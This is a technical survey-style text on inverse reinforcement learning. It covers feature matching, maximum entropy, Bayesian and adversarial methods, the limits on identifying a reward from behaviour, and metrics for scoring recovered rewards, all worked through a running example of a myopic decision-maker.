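The value of the policy is then w · F(π). The algorithm takes the demonstrator's trajectories and proceeds as follows:

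1. Average the feature totals over the trajectories to estimate the demonstrator's feature counts, F_D.
2. Start a list of candidate policies with any policy, and compute its feature counts.
3. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every candidate by the largest margin.
4. If that margin is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 3.

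At the end, the learner mixes the candidates by drawing one at random at the start of each run. It sets the probabilities so that the mixture's feature counts are as close as possible to the demonstrator's, which brings them within ε. For any true weights w of length at most 1, the difference in value between the mixture and the demonstrator is then

|w · F(mixture) − w · F_D| ≤ ε.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features, k. They also show how many trajectories are enough for the learner to come within ε of the demonstrator with probability 1 − δ:

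m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

With five features, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 21,000 trajectories. The tolerance ε is 5% of the largest possible value, which is 10. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest discrepancy between the two.

This guarantee holds without a behavioural model, but the learner reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes on average. In the running example, the person always takes the near option, so a learner that matches them also takes it and earns 1 instead of a possible 2.43.

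Syed and Schapire (2008), in *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning*, showed that a learner can sometimes do much better than the demonstrator. They treat the task as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make the policy look worst compared with the demonstrator:

max over π of min over w of w · (F(π) − F_D)

The weights must add up to 1 and be non-negative, which requires knowing in advance that more of each feature is better. In each round, the opponent shifts weight towards the features on which the learner does badly, and the learner responds with the best policy for the new weights. The average of these policies approaches the solution of the game. The value of the game is never below zero, because the learner could always copy the demonstrator.

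Suppose a driver scores 0.4 for speed and 0.5 for safety, and another policy would score 0.6 for both. The other policy is better by at least 0.1 whatever the weights are, so the game-theoretic learner favours it, whereas feature matching would aim for the driver's own scores. The game-theoretic learner can therefore correct a mistake that lowers the demonstrator's score on every feature, but a mistake that trades one feature for another looks like a preference. The myopic person gains the near reward by giving up the far one, so if those two rewards are the features, the game-theoretic learner also takes the near option.

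### Maximum entropy as maximum likelihood

Margin methods look for a reward under which the demonstration clearly beats every alternative. Rawat and Rust report Ziebart's objection that real demonstrations are noisy and that the features always omit something the expert cared about. Ziebart's methods instead choose the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. They model behaviour using maximum causal entropy, under which the probability of action a in state s is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q and V are soft values and β is set to 1.

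Let the reward be r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), with unknown weights θ. The learner chooses θ to maximise the average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, discounted over time:

L(θ) = E_D[ Σ γ^t log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Here E_D is the average over the demonstrator's trajectories, and π is the policy the model predicts for θ. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses four steps to derive the gradient of L, the direction in which θ should change.

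First, replace log π(a_t | s_t) with Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t).

Second, replace Q(s_t, a_t) with r(s_t, a_t) plus γ times the expected soft value of the next state. The soft value of each later state now appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only the starting state's value remains:

L(θ) = E_D[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] − V(s₀)

The cancellation requires the transitions in the data to occur as often as the transition function predicts, which is approximately true of large datasets.

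Third, differentiate the first term with respect to θ. Since r = θ · φ, the result is the demonstrator's observed feature counts, F_D.

Fourth, differentiate V(s₀). The soft value is the logarithm of Σ exp(Q(s, a)), so its derivative is an average over actions, weighted by their probabilities:

∇V(s) = Σ π(a | s) ∇Q(s, a)

∇Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ∇V(s′)

Substituting each equation into the other, step after step, adds up the features that the model expects the demonstrator to encounter. The derivative of V(s₀) is therefore F(π), and

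∇L(θ) = F_D − F(π).

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the counts expected under the model. If the demonstrator encounters a feature more often than the model predicts, the learner raises that feature's weight. At the maximum the two counts are equal, so maximum likelihood also matches the demonstrator's feature counts, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does.

The algorithm repeats three operations until the weights converge. It solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, follows the resulting policy forward to compute the expected feature counts, and moves the weights slightly along the gradient. When the reward is linear, the algorithm cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues applied the approach to taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh in 2008 and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out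 paths.

That first version was the non-causal method, which mishandles random outcomes because it gives each trajectory a probability proportional to

exp(total reward + log-probability of the random outcomes).

Under this formula, a chance event with a probability of 1% reduces a trajectory's probability only as much as losing 4.6 units of reward would, since log 0.01 is about −4.6. A large enough reward would therefore make a trajectory that depends on this event highly probable, even though the demonstrator cannot control whether the event happens.

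In the running example, the noisy myopic person takes the far option 44% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 starts from x = 0, where its model predicts 27%. The gradient is 0.81 × (0.44 − 0.27), or about 0.14, so the learner raises x. It stops at x = 0.93, where the model also predicts 44%.

Unlike the linear program, maximum likelihood can tolerate an occasional mistake. Given 99 far choices and one near choice, a learner that assumes optimality must infer that x is 1.23, whereas a maximum-likelihood learner with β = 3 infers 3.1, close to the true value of 3. With β = 1 the estimate rises to 6.9, because this β implies many more mistakes than the data contain unless the far reward is very large.

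Frequent mistakes are more damaging than rare ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* notes that maximum likelihood tends to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it isn't optimal. The paper instead works with sets of feasible rewards for several imperfect demonstrators.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) returns a probability for every candidate reward instead of a single best one. The learner starts with a prior P(r), which states how plausible each reward is before any observation. After observing a dataset D of states and actions, it computes the posterior:

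P(r | D) ∝ P(r) × Π [ exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)) ]

The product runs over the observed state-action pairs (s, a), the sum runs over the actions b available in s, and Q is the optimal Q-function for the reward r. The symbol ∝ means the learner rescales the results to add up to 1. The behavioural model is Boltzmann rationality with noise on optimal Q-values. Rawat and Rust point out that this model treats random choice as a failure to optimise.

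There are usually too many candidate rewards to list, so the learner samples them with Markov chain Monte Carlo. It makes a small random change to the current reward, solves the MDP again, and keeps the new reward with a probability that depends on how well it explains the data compared with the current one. Over many repetitions, the fraction of time the chain spends on each reward approaches that reward's posterior probability. Solving an MDP for every proposal is slow, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that Bayesian IRL had worked only in relatively simple environments. The learner can then plan using the average reward under the posterior, because a policy's expected value depends on the posterior only through that average.

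In Bayesian terms, the linear program's penalty acts as a prior over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's margin method corresponds to finding the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Preferring sparse rewards therefore amounts to assuming in advance that most states have no reward.

Suppose a Bayesian learner considers x = 1 and x = 3 equally likely and assumes β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Under this model, a person would take the near option 19% of the time if x is 3 and 55% of the time if x is 1. After seeing one near choice, the learner lowers the probability of x = 3 from 50% to 26%. A few far choices would raise it again. But if the person is myopic and takes the near option ten times in a row, the probability of x = 3 falls to about 1 in 33,000, even though 3 is the true value. This happens because the posterior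 accounts for uncertainty about the reward, but not for the possibility that the behavioural model is wrong.

### Adversarial and deep methods

The likelihood method has to solve the MDP after every change to the weights, which is impractical for problems such as controlling a robot whose joints can take any angle. Rawat and Rust describe how later methods avoid this. Guided cost learning replaces the weighted features with a neural network and estimates the expected counts from sampled trajectories. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, and rewards the learner's policy for pairs that the discriminator cannot tell apart from the demonstrator's. Adversarial IRL divides the discriminator's output into a reward and a term that absorbs the effects of the environment, so that the learner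 can reuse the reward in other environments. This division is guaranteed to be correct only if each action has only one possible outcome in a given state and the reward depends only on the state. These methods build on the maximum entropy model, and they treat a habitual mistake as part of the behaviour they should match.

### Classification, regression and confidence intervals

Economists estimate dynamic discrete choice models in much the same way as maximum entropy IRL. In Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, from 1987, an outer loop adjusts the reward to raise the likelihood, and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation each time. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a shortcut. Under the soft model,

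log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b),

so the learner can estimate how often people choose each action and read off the differences in value without solving the MDP repeatedly.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this idea. It starts from the fact that r(s, a) = log π(a | s) is always a solution. With that reward, the soft value of every state is the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities, which is log 1 = 0, and the model reproduces π exactly. To select a more meaningful reward, the designer has to supply some outside knowledge, such as the reward for doing nothing. In general, the designer chooses a reference policy ρ and states its average reward g(s) in each state. The procedure is then:

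1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, which gives π(a | s).
2. Use regression to solve Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], where a′ is the action that ρ would take in the next state s′.
3. Compute the reward as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ ρ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

Step 2 only evaluates a fixed policy, which standard software can do. In experiments, the method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier one, DeepPQR, which depends on a single reference action and becomes unreliable when that action is rare. If the learner only needs to compare policies in the same environment, it can stop after step 1, since log π already gives the right differences in value under the model.

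The shortcut also works in the running example. A classifier trained on the noisy myopic person's choices estimates that the person takes the far option 44% of the time. The log-odds are −0.25, so the far option is worth 0.75, which is 0.25 less than the near one. Dividing 0.75 by 0.81 gives x = 0.93, the same answer as the gradient method.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add valid confidence intervals. Flexible machine-learning estimates are usually biased, because the methods smooth the data, and an interval that ignores the bias can be misleading. Their estimators add a correction that removes the main part of the bias, so that the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. The intervals can cover, for example, the value of a policy that nobody has tried,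 or the value that people would obtain if some of their options disappeared.

These intervals measure sampling error and are calculated on the assumption that the soft model is correct. After 1,000 choices by the noisy myopic person, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for x, computed with the wrong discount factor, runs from 0.77 to 1.08. After 100,000 choices it runs from 0.91 to 0.94, still far from the true value of 3.

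Other recent work combines the two fields' methods for large problems. Rawat and Rust describe an estimator by Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) that uses Hotz and Miller's shortcut with temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning technique, and so doesn't need a model of the transition probabilities. Lee and colleagues (2026) used adversarial IRL to study readers of serial fiction, including each chapter's text in the state. They fixed the reward for quitting at zero, as an economist would, and used the recovered preferences to predict how readers would respond to different paywalls.

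Economists and IRL researchers interpret apparent mistakes differently even when they use the same equations. In the economists' model, a person who takes the apparently worse option has seen some advantage in it that the researcher cannot observe, so the choice was optimal. In Bayesian IRL, the same choice is treated as an error.

### The inferred value of the far reward

The table shows what different learners infer from myopic people. In every row, the true x is 3 and the person's discount factor is 0.5, so the person values the far option at 0.75.

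| Person's choices | Learner's behavioural model | Inferred x |
|---|---|---|
| Always near | Optimal, discount factor 0.9 | at most 1.23 |
| Near 56% of the time | Boltzmann, β = 1, discount factor 0.9 | 0.93 |
| Always near | Optimal apart from myopia, discount factor 0.5 | at most 4 |
| Near 56% of the time | Boltzmann, β = 1, discount factor 0.5 | 3 |

A learner with the correct discount factor values the far option at 0.25x. From the noisy person's choices, it infers that this value is 0.75, so x = 3. From the noiseless person's choices, it learns only that 0.25x is at most 1, which fits the true value of x but fits x = 0 equally well. Noise helps the learner here because the frequency of each choice shows how close the two values are, while noiseless choices show only which is larger.

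If the learner assumes noisy choices, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of x for the person who always takes the near option. Whatever x is, the model predicts some far choices and the data contain none, so the gradient keeps pushing x down. Keeping the estimate finite requires a prior or a limit on the size of the reward.

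## Why behaviour alone does not determine the reward

Many rewards can fit a person's behaviour, even when the learner observes their entire policy. Some of this ambiguity remains when the learner knows exactly how the person plans, because people who want different things can act in the same way. If the learner must also infer how the person plans, any reward can fit the behaviour, including the opposite of the true one.

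### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose first that the learner knows the planner. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so a learner that assumes optimality cannot rule out that the person has no preferences. Under Boltzmann rationality, a person with no preferences would choose at random, so any consistent pattern in the choices rules out a constant reward.

Adding the same number to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that all courses of action last equally long. In the running example, the near option ends the task after one step and the far option takes three. Subtracting 1 at every step until the task ends makes the near option worth 0 and the far one −0.28, which reverses the choice. Theorists avoid this problem by treating a finished task as staying in a final state forever, where the added number still applies.

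Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes only the units. Two other changes are less obvious.

Potential shaping moves reward from one moment to another. It uses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns any number to each state:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. The loss is discounted by one more step, so it cancels the gain. Over a whole trajectory only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy.

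In the running example, let the potential be 2.7 at the halfway point, 3 at the point where the person collects the far reward, and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward is then 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43 for setting out and 0 for arriving. A person who enjoys setting out and does not care about arriving therefore behaves exactly like one who wants the reward of 3 at the end.

Redistribution over next states applies when an action has several possible outcomes. Only the average reward of an action affects its value, so R₁ and R₂ lead to the same behaviour if

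Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′)

for every state and action. Suppose a gamble succeeds 40% of the time, and the person gets 3 for winning and 0 for losing, an average of 1.2. A person who gets 0 for winning and 2 for losing also averages 1.2, and both prefer the gamble to a certain reward of 1. Rewards for outcomes that never occur can take any value.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, in a given environment with a given discount factor, if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over next states turns one into the other. This list is complete in that sense. The theorem first appeared in their 2023 paper. Adding a constant c needs no separate mention, because it is potential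 shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

How much the learner can infer about the reward depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions. Under Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy, the full policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. It also determines the reward's scale if the learner knows the demonstrator's rationality parameter β. Potential shaping and redistribution don't change how policies rank, so the learner recovers the correct ranking of all policies.

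An optimal demonstrator reveals less about the reward. Suppose the near option is worth 1, the far option 2.43, and a third option 2. An optimal person always takes the far option, so the learner can't tell which of the other two is better. If the far option later disappears, the learner may recommend the worse of the two. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour leaves the ranking ambiguous in every environment except those with a single state and two actions.

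### Planning in a new environment

None of these changes affects planning in the environment where the learner observed the person, but they can affect it when the learner uses the reward in another environment.

| Change to the reward | Same environment | New transition probabilities | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Added constant | harmless | harmless | harmless |
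| Potential shaping | harmless | harmless if the reward covers every next state | can change the best policy |
| Redistribution over next states | harmless | can change the best policy | harmless |

The gains and losses from potential shaping cancel only when the planner uses the same discount factor as the shaping formula. With a discount factor of 0.5, the far option's true reward has a discounted value of 0.75, so the near option is better. Under the shaped reward, setting out for the far option still gives an immediate reward of 2.43, so a planner would wrongly choose it.

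Redistribution depends on the transition probabilities in the same way. If the gamble's chance of success rises to 80%, its true value is 2.4. A learner that had inferred rewards of 0 for winning and 2 for losing would value it at 0.4 and turn it down.

Even a tiny change in the environment can make a planner with the wrong reward choose badly. A reward of −57 for winning and 40 for losing also averages 1.2 when the chance of success is 40%. At 41% the average falls to 0.23, and the planner turns down a gamble that is really worth 1.23. Skalse and Abate prove that, under all three standard behavioural models, there is no guarantee of a good policy if the transition probabilities differ in even one state. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

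These are worst cases, and limiting the size of rewards would exclude the most extreme ones. Many algorithms also assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, which rules out redistribution. But the shaping term then becomes γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so a shaped reward depends on the original transition probabilities and can fail when they change.

### Observing people in several environments

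Demonstrations from a second environment can remove most of this ambiguity. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for demonstrators who follow the maximum causal entropy model. From one person's policy, the learner can pick any value v(s) for each state and find a reward that fits:

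r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

That leaves one free number per state. If a second person has the same reward but acts in a different environment, the learner can write the same equation for both people and equate the right-hand sides. This eliminates the reward and leaves one linear equation for each state-action pair. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 equations for 20 unknown values. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if 19 of the equations are independent, or 2|S| − 1 in general, where |S| is the number of states.

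Two people in the same environment can also be enough if they discount differently. Suppose the learner knows that the near reward is 1 and that β = 1, but allows for a reward b for setting out as well as x for arriving. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 takes the far option 81% of the time, which implies

b + 0.81x = 2.43.

The true answer, x = 3 and b = 0, fits, but so does x = 0 and b = 2.43. A second person with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.5 takes the far option 44% of the time, so

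b + 0.25x = 0.75.

Subtracting gives 0.56x = 1.68, so x = 3 and b = 0. The calculation works only because the learner knows both discount factors.

Some parts of a reward remain hidden no matter how many people the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of the person's actions and of everything else. A person who loves sunshine and one who hates it may behave identically because neither can change the weather. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner cannot influence the weather either. More generally, Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which a reward that fits two demonstrators yields an optimal policy in a third environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

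### Choosing where to observe

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. The learner first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward roughly. It then identifies which aspects of the reward are still uncertain and requests a demonstration in the environment where they would affect behaviour most. Villin and colleagues prove that after the initial phase, the value lost in the worst environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent parameters of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, a further error remains if planning there depends on something that none of the available environments reveals.

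In tests on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of unknown value, a version of the method that skipped the initial cycling needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as plain cycling did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. The demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the reachable cells had the same reward.

In another test, Villin and colleagues gave the learner 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten environments and measured its largest loss of value across 1,000 new ones. The loss was 0.13 with active selection, 0.20 with cycling and 0.24 for IRL from a single environment. Behaviour cloning from a single environment lost 0.20, so in this test a reward learned from one environment transferred worse than a policy, contrary to the usual argument that rewards transfer better.

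All these demonstrators followed the learner's model exactly. For a slightly mistaken demonstrator, Villin and colleagues prove that the value lost is, up to constant factors, at most

estimation error + ε,

where ε is the most value that the demonstrator's own mistakes lose in any of the available environments. The estimation error shrinks with more demonstrations, but ε does not. The learned reward therefore transfers about as well as the demonstrator performs.

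A wrong β is one such mistake, but it only rescales the recovered reward unless something else fixes the scale. Rescaling does not affect a planner that always takes the best action. In the bound, ε grows with the square of the relative error in β only because Villin and colleagues include an entropy bonus when they score policies.

The bound also assumes that the mistaken demonstrator acts as if optimising one slightly wrong reward, the same in every environment. Myopia violates this assumption. The noisy person with a discount factor of 0.5 appears to have x = 0.93 to a learner that assumes a factor of 0.9, when the far reward is two steps away. When the delay is one step, the person values the reward at 1.5, and the same learner infers that x is 1.67. The learner can tell from this contradiction that its behavioural model is wrong, but not which other model is right.

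### When the planner is unknown too

A natural response is to infer the planner and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this fails without further assumptions. They give the learner the person's entire policy π, so that lack of data plays no part. The learner then looks for a planner p and a reward R that together produce the policy:

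p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner that maps R to π, because a planner can ignore its input and always return π. We therefore cannot rule out any reward from behaviour alone.

Consider a person who always takes the far option. Among the pairs that fit are:

- a person who wants the far reward and plans well;
- a person who wants nothing and follows a fixed habit;
- a person who thinks only about the next action and is happy whenever it is the one that π prescribes;
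- a person who dreads the far reward more than the near one and plans perfectly to get the worst possible outcome.

The last pair comes from a general construction. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that, given a reward R, does what p would do given −R, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), which is π. For example, a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R do the same thing in every state.

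Acting on the wrong pair can lead to high regret. Under R, a policy's regret is the highest achievable value minus the policy's value. Under −R, it is the policy's value minus the lowest achievable value. The two regrets add up to the range from lowest to highest, so at least one is half the range or more. In the running example, the range is 2.43 − 1 = 1.43. An assistant that takes the far option loses nothing if the person wants the reward and 1.43 if the person dreads it. An assistant that chooses by coin toss loses about 0.72 on average in either case. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved a general version of this result in 2017, for agents that observe a corrupted reward.

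Observing the person in more environments does not show whether the reward is r or −r. In the notation π = D(w, r), where w is the environment without its reward, the negated planner −D satisfies (−D)(w, −r) = D(w, r) for every w, so the two explanations predict the same actions in every environment. Extra environments helped in the earlier examples because the learner already knew the planner. They can also rule out a particular planner, as they did with the myopic person, but they cannot distinguish a myopic person who wants something and maximises reward from a myopic person who dreads it and minimises reward.

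### Does simplicity single out the true pair?

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in three steps that this rule does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object.

1. A program that contains any fitting pair can compute π by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn π into "wants nothing and follows π". This empty explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. The same holds for the person who is happy whenever the next action is the one in π.
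2. Negating both the planner and the reward takes only a few more symbols, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally complex.
3. The true pair is probably much more complex than the empty ones, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are.

The first two steps are proofs that assume a programming language in which these operations are short, and the third is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the person has to treat this as an error and give its size for each kind of product. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and even one person's view can vary between occasions,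 which suggests that the policy does not determine what is irrational. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not help, because simulating a fixed habit takes no longer than running the policy.

One NIPS 2018 referee considered the simplicity argument the paper's main contribution, since the regret result was close to Everitt's. The referee first found the assumption about complexity unjustified, but later accepted the authors' explanation.

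Critics in online discussions have objected that if the argument shows simplicity cannot identify the right explanation of people's behaviour, it should show the same for physics, where simplicity seems to work. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions. An empty universe with a single law that lists everything that ever happens would fit just as well, and it could be built from the history in the same few lines.

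Physicists can predict events with any split between laws and initial conditions that generates the right events, and simplicity may work equally well for predicting what a person will do next. An assistant, however, needs the reward itself, and two planner-reward pairs that predict the same actions can call for opposite kinds of help. The critics reply that physicists also need the right split, to work out what would have happened under other conditions. But physicists can set up new initial conditions and see whether the same laws hold, while a learner that only watches a person cannot give them a new reward and see what the same planner does with it.

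The objection is stronger against the third step. If wants and planning produce human behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour might contain the true pair, making the empty explanations slightly longer. The proofs do not rule this out. But the true pair and its negation would still differ by only a few symbols, and which is shorter could depend on the programming language.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

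One way to narrow down the possible rewards is to assume that the person is close to optimal. This rules out a person who always gets the worst result by their own reward, but not one who is rewarded just for following the observed policy π, since that person's behaviour is perfectly optimal. A learner that selects explanations with fewer mistakes will therefore treat every mistake as a preference unless it also restricts what people can want. The behaviour cannot justify the assumption of near-optimality, because a person minimising the opposite reward would behave identically.

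Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to observe the person in tasks where the learner already knows the reward. Suppose an experimenter pays a person in cash, 1 for the near option or 3 for the far one, and the person takes the near option. The learner can conclude that the person is not an optimal planner with a discount factor of 0.9, and myopia becomes a possible explanation. With enough such tasks, the learner could estimate how the person plans and use that estimate to infer unknown rewards. This also rules out the minimiser, who would avoid the better-paid option even when the delay was negligible. But the learner has to assume that the person wanted the money and plans the same way when no money is involved. The method is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the known rewards supply information that behaviour alone lacks. Shah and colleagues built algorithms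 on both near-optimality and known rewards.

People's statements about what they want do not determine the reward either, because the learner treats a statement as one more action, and a planner that minimises reward could produce it too. To infer the reward from statements, the learner has to assume that people are usually sincere and know what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann call premises of this kind normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake. They point out that people judge one another's wants and errors all the time and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. The theorem therefore does not rule out learning what people want, provided someone supplies these assumptions.

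Looking inside the planner might also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These rewards are opposites but lead to the same action. An observer who could read Alice's algorithm could tell them apart by checking whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. However, the observer would still have to assume that a variable labelled as the probability of winning represents that probability, and variables in a human brain have no labels.

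## How a recovered reward is scored against the optimal policy

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so an inferred reward may differ a lot from the true one and still be useful. Researchers usually test an inferred reward by using it to plan a policy, then measuring how well that policy does under the true reward. Others compare the two rewards directly, but they disagree about which comparison to use.

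### The share of optimal value

Shah and colleagues report the share of optimal value, which takes four steps to compute:

1. Infer a reward r̂ from the demonstrator's behaviour.
2. Find the policy π̂ that is optimal under r̂.
3. Compute the value of π̂ under the true reward r.
4. Divide by the value of π*, the policy that is optimal under r.

With a subscript for the reward that supplies the value,

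share = V_r(π̂) / V_r(π*).

In the running example, the optimal policy takes the far option and earns 2.43. A learner that observes the noisy myopic person and assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that x is 0.93. It therefore values the far option at 0.75, takes the near option and earns 1. Its share of the optimal return is 1/2.43, or 41%.

The evaluator has to know the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that this is rarely possible outside benchmarks, so most published scores concern simulated demonstrators. The evaluator must also decide what counts as a mistake. The 41% figure comes from treating the person's discount factor of 0.5 as a bias and scoring the learner with 0.9. If the person really cares that little about later rewards, the near option is better for them, and the same learner scores 100%.

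Step 2 is exact only in small environments. For a simulated robot, researchers train a policy on r̂ by reinforcement learning, and the training can fail even when the reward is good. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial IRL in a maze where a point has to get around a wall. The policies trained alongside the rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). Policies trained from scratch on the same learned rewards earned −27 and −31, so a paper that scored only the original policies would have reported a success. The learned rewards seem to have been reasonable only for the movements that the original policies made.

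### The demonstrator's own share

The demonstrator's behaviour also earns a share of the optimal value, which can differ a lot from the learner's share. The unbiased person with β = 1 takes the far option 81% of the time and earns 0.81 × 2.43 + 0.19 × 1 = 2.15 on average, which is 89% of the optimum. A learner that infers x = 3 from these choices always takes the far option and scores 100%, because it plans without the person's random errors.

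The table gives both scores for the noisy demonstrators introduced earlier, all with β = 1. The learner always assumes an unbiased person with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's share | Inferred x | Learner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak only, α = 1 | 93% | 3.7 | 100% |
| Unbiased | 89% | 3 | 100% |
| Prospect-style rewards | 77% | 1.8 | 100% |
| Myopic, discount factor 0.5 | 67% | 0.93 | 41% |
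| Hyperbolic curve, k = 2 | 65% | 0.74 | 41% |
| Short horizon, h = 2 | 57% | 0 | 41% |

The learner gets x wrong for five of these six people, but the mistake lowers its score only if the inferred x is below 1.23, where the learner starts to prefer the near option. With a single decision, the score can only be 100% or 41%. In a task with many decisions, the score changes in smaller steps, but an error in the reward still affects it only by changing a decision.

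In the last three rows, the learner does worse than the person it learned from. A noisy myopic person sometimes takes the far option by accident, but the learner never does because it plans perfectly on the wrong reward. Behaviour cloning on the myopic person's demonstrations would have earned 67%, so inferring a reward is worse than copying in this case.

### Regret and normalised return

Regret is the same comparison written as a difference:

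regret = V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂).

The misled learner's regret is 2.43 − 1 = 1.43. Many IRL papers average this quantity over the task's possible starting states and report it as the expected value difference. If half the runs began at the halfway point, where the learner can only continue to the far reward, the average would fall to about 0.72. Two papers' figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same starting states.

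The share of optimal value depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 10 to the value of both outcomes gives the misled learner 11 out of a possible 12.43, which raises its share from 41% to 88%, though it makes the same mistake and loses the same amount. Subtracting 3 from both original values gives −2 and −0.57, and a meaningless share of 351%. Gridworlds with penalties can produce negative shares for similar reasons.

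Normalised return avoids this by measuring from the value of a random policy:

(V_r(π̂) − V_r(random)) / (V_r(π*) − V_r(random)).

This score is 0 for random choice and 1 for the optimal policy. Choosing at random between the two options earns 1.715 on average, so the misled learner scores (1 − 1.715) / (2.43 − 1.715) = −1, before and after the addition of 10. The negative score also shows that the learner would have done better by choosing at random, which the 41% figure does not show. However, the score becomes unstable when random behaviour is almost optimal, because the denominator is then close to zero.

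*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) divides regret by the difference between the best and worst achievable values. The result ranges from 0 (optimal) to 1 (the worst possible policy), but calculating it requires working out the worst policy.

| Measure for the misled learner | Original rewards | Both outcomes plus 10 | All rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of optimal value | 41% | 88% | 41% |
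| Regret | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.86 |
| Normalised return | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Regret divided by range | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### The reversed measure

Some researchers exchange the roles of the two rewards. They take the truly optimal policy π* and compute how suboptimal it looks under the inferred reward:

max V_r̂(π) − V_r̂(π*),

where the maximum runs over all policies π. For the misled learner, the near option is worth 1 and the far option 0.75, so the truly optimal policy appears to lose 0.25. The result is zero exactly when r̂ is one of the rewards that make π* optimal. This suits methods that return a whole set of candidate rewards, since the evaluator can report the worst result in the set.

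A constant reward gets a perfect score on this measure because it makes every policy optimal. But a planner using this reward does not rank the far option above the others. If it breaks the tie at random, it earns 71% of the optimum, and if it always breaks the tie the wrong way, it earns 41%.

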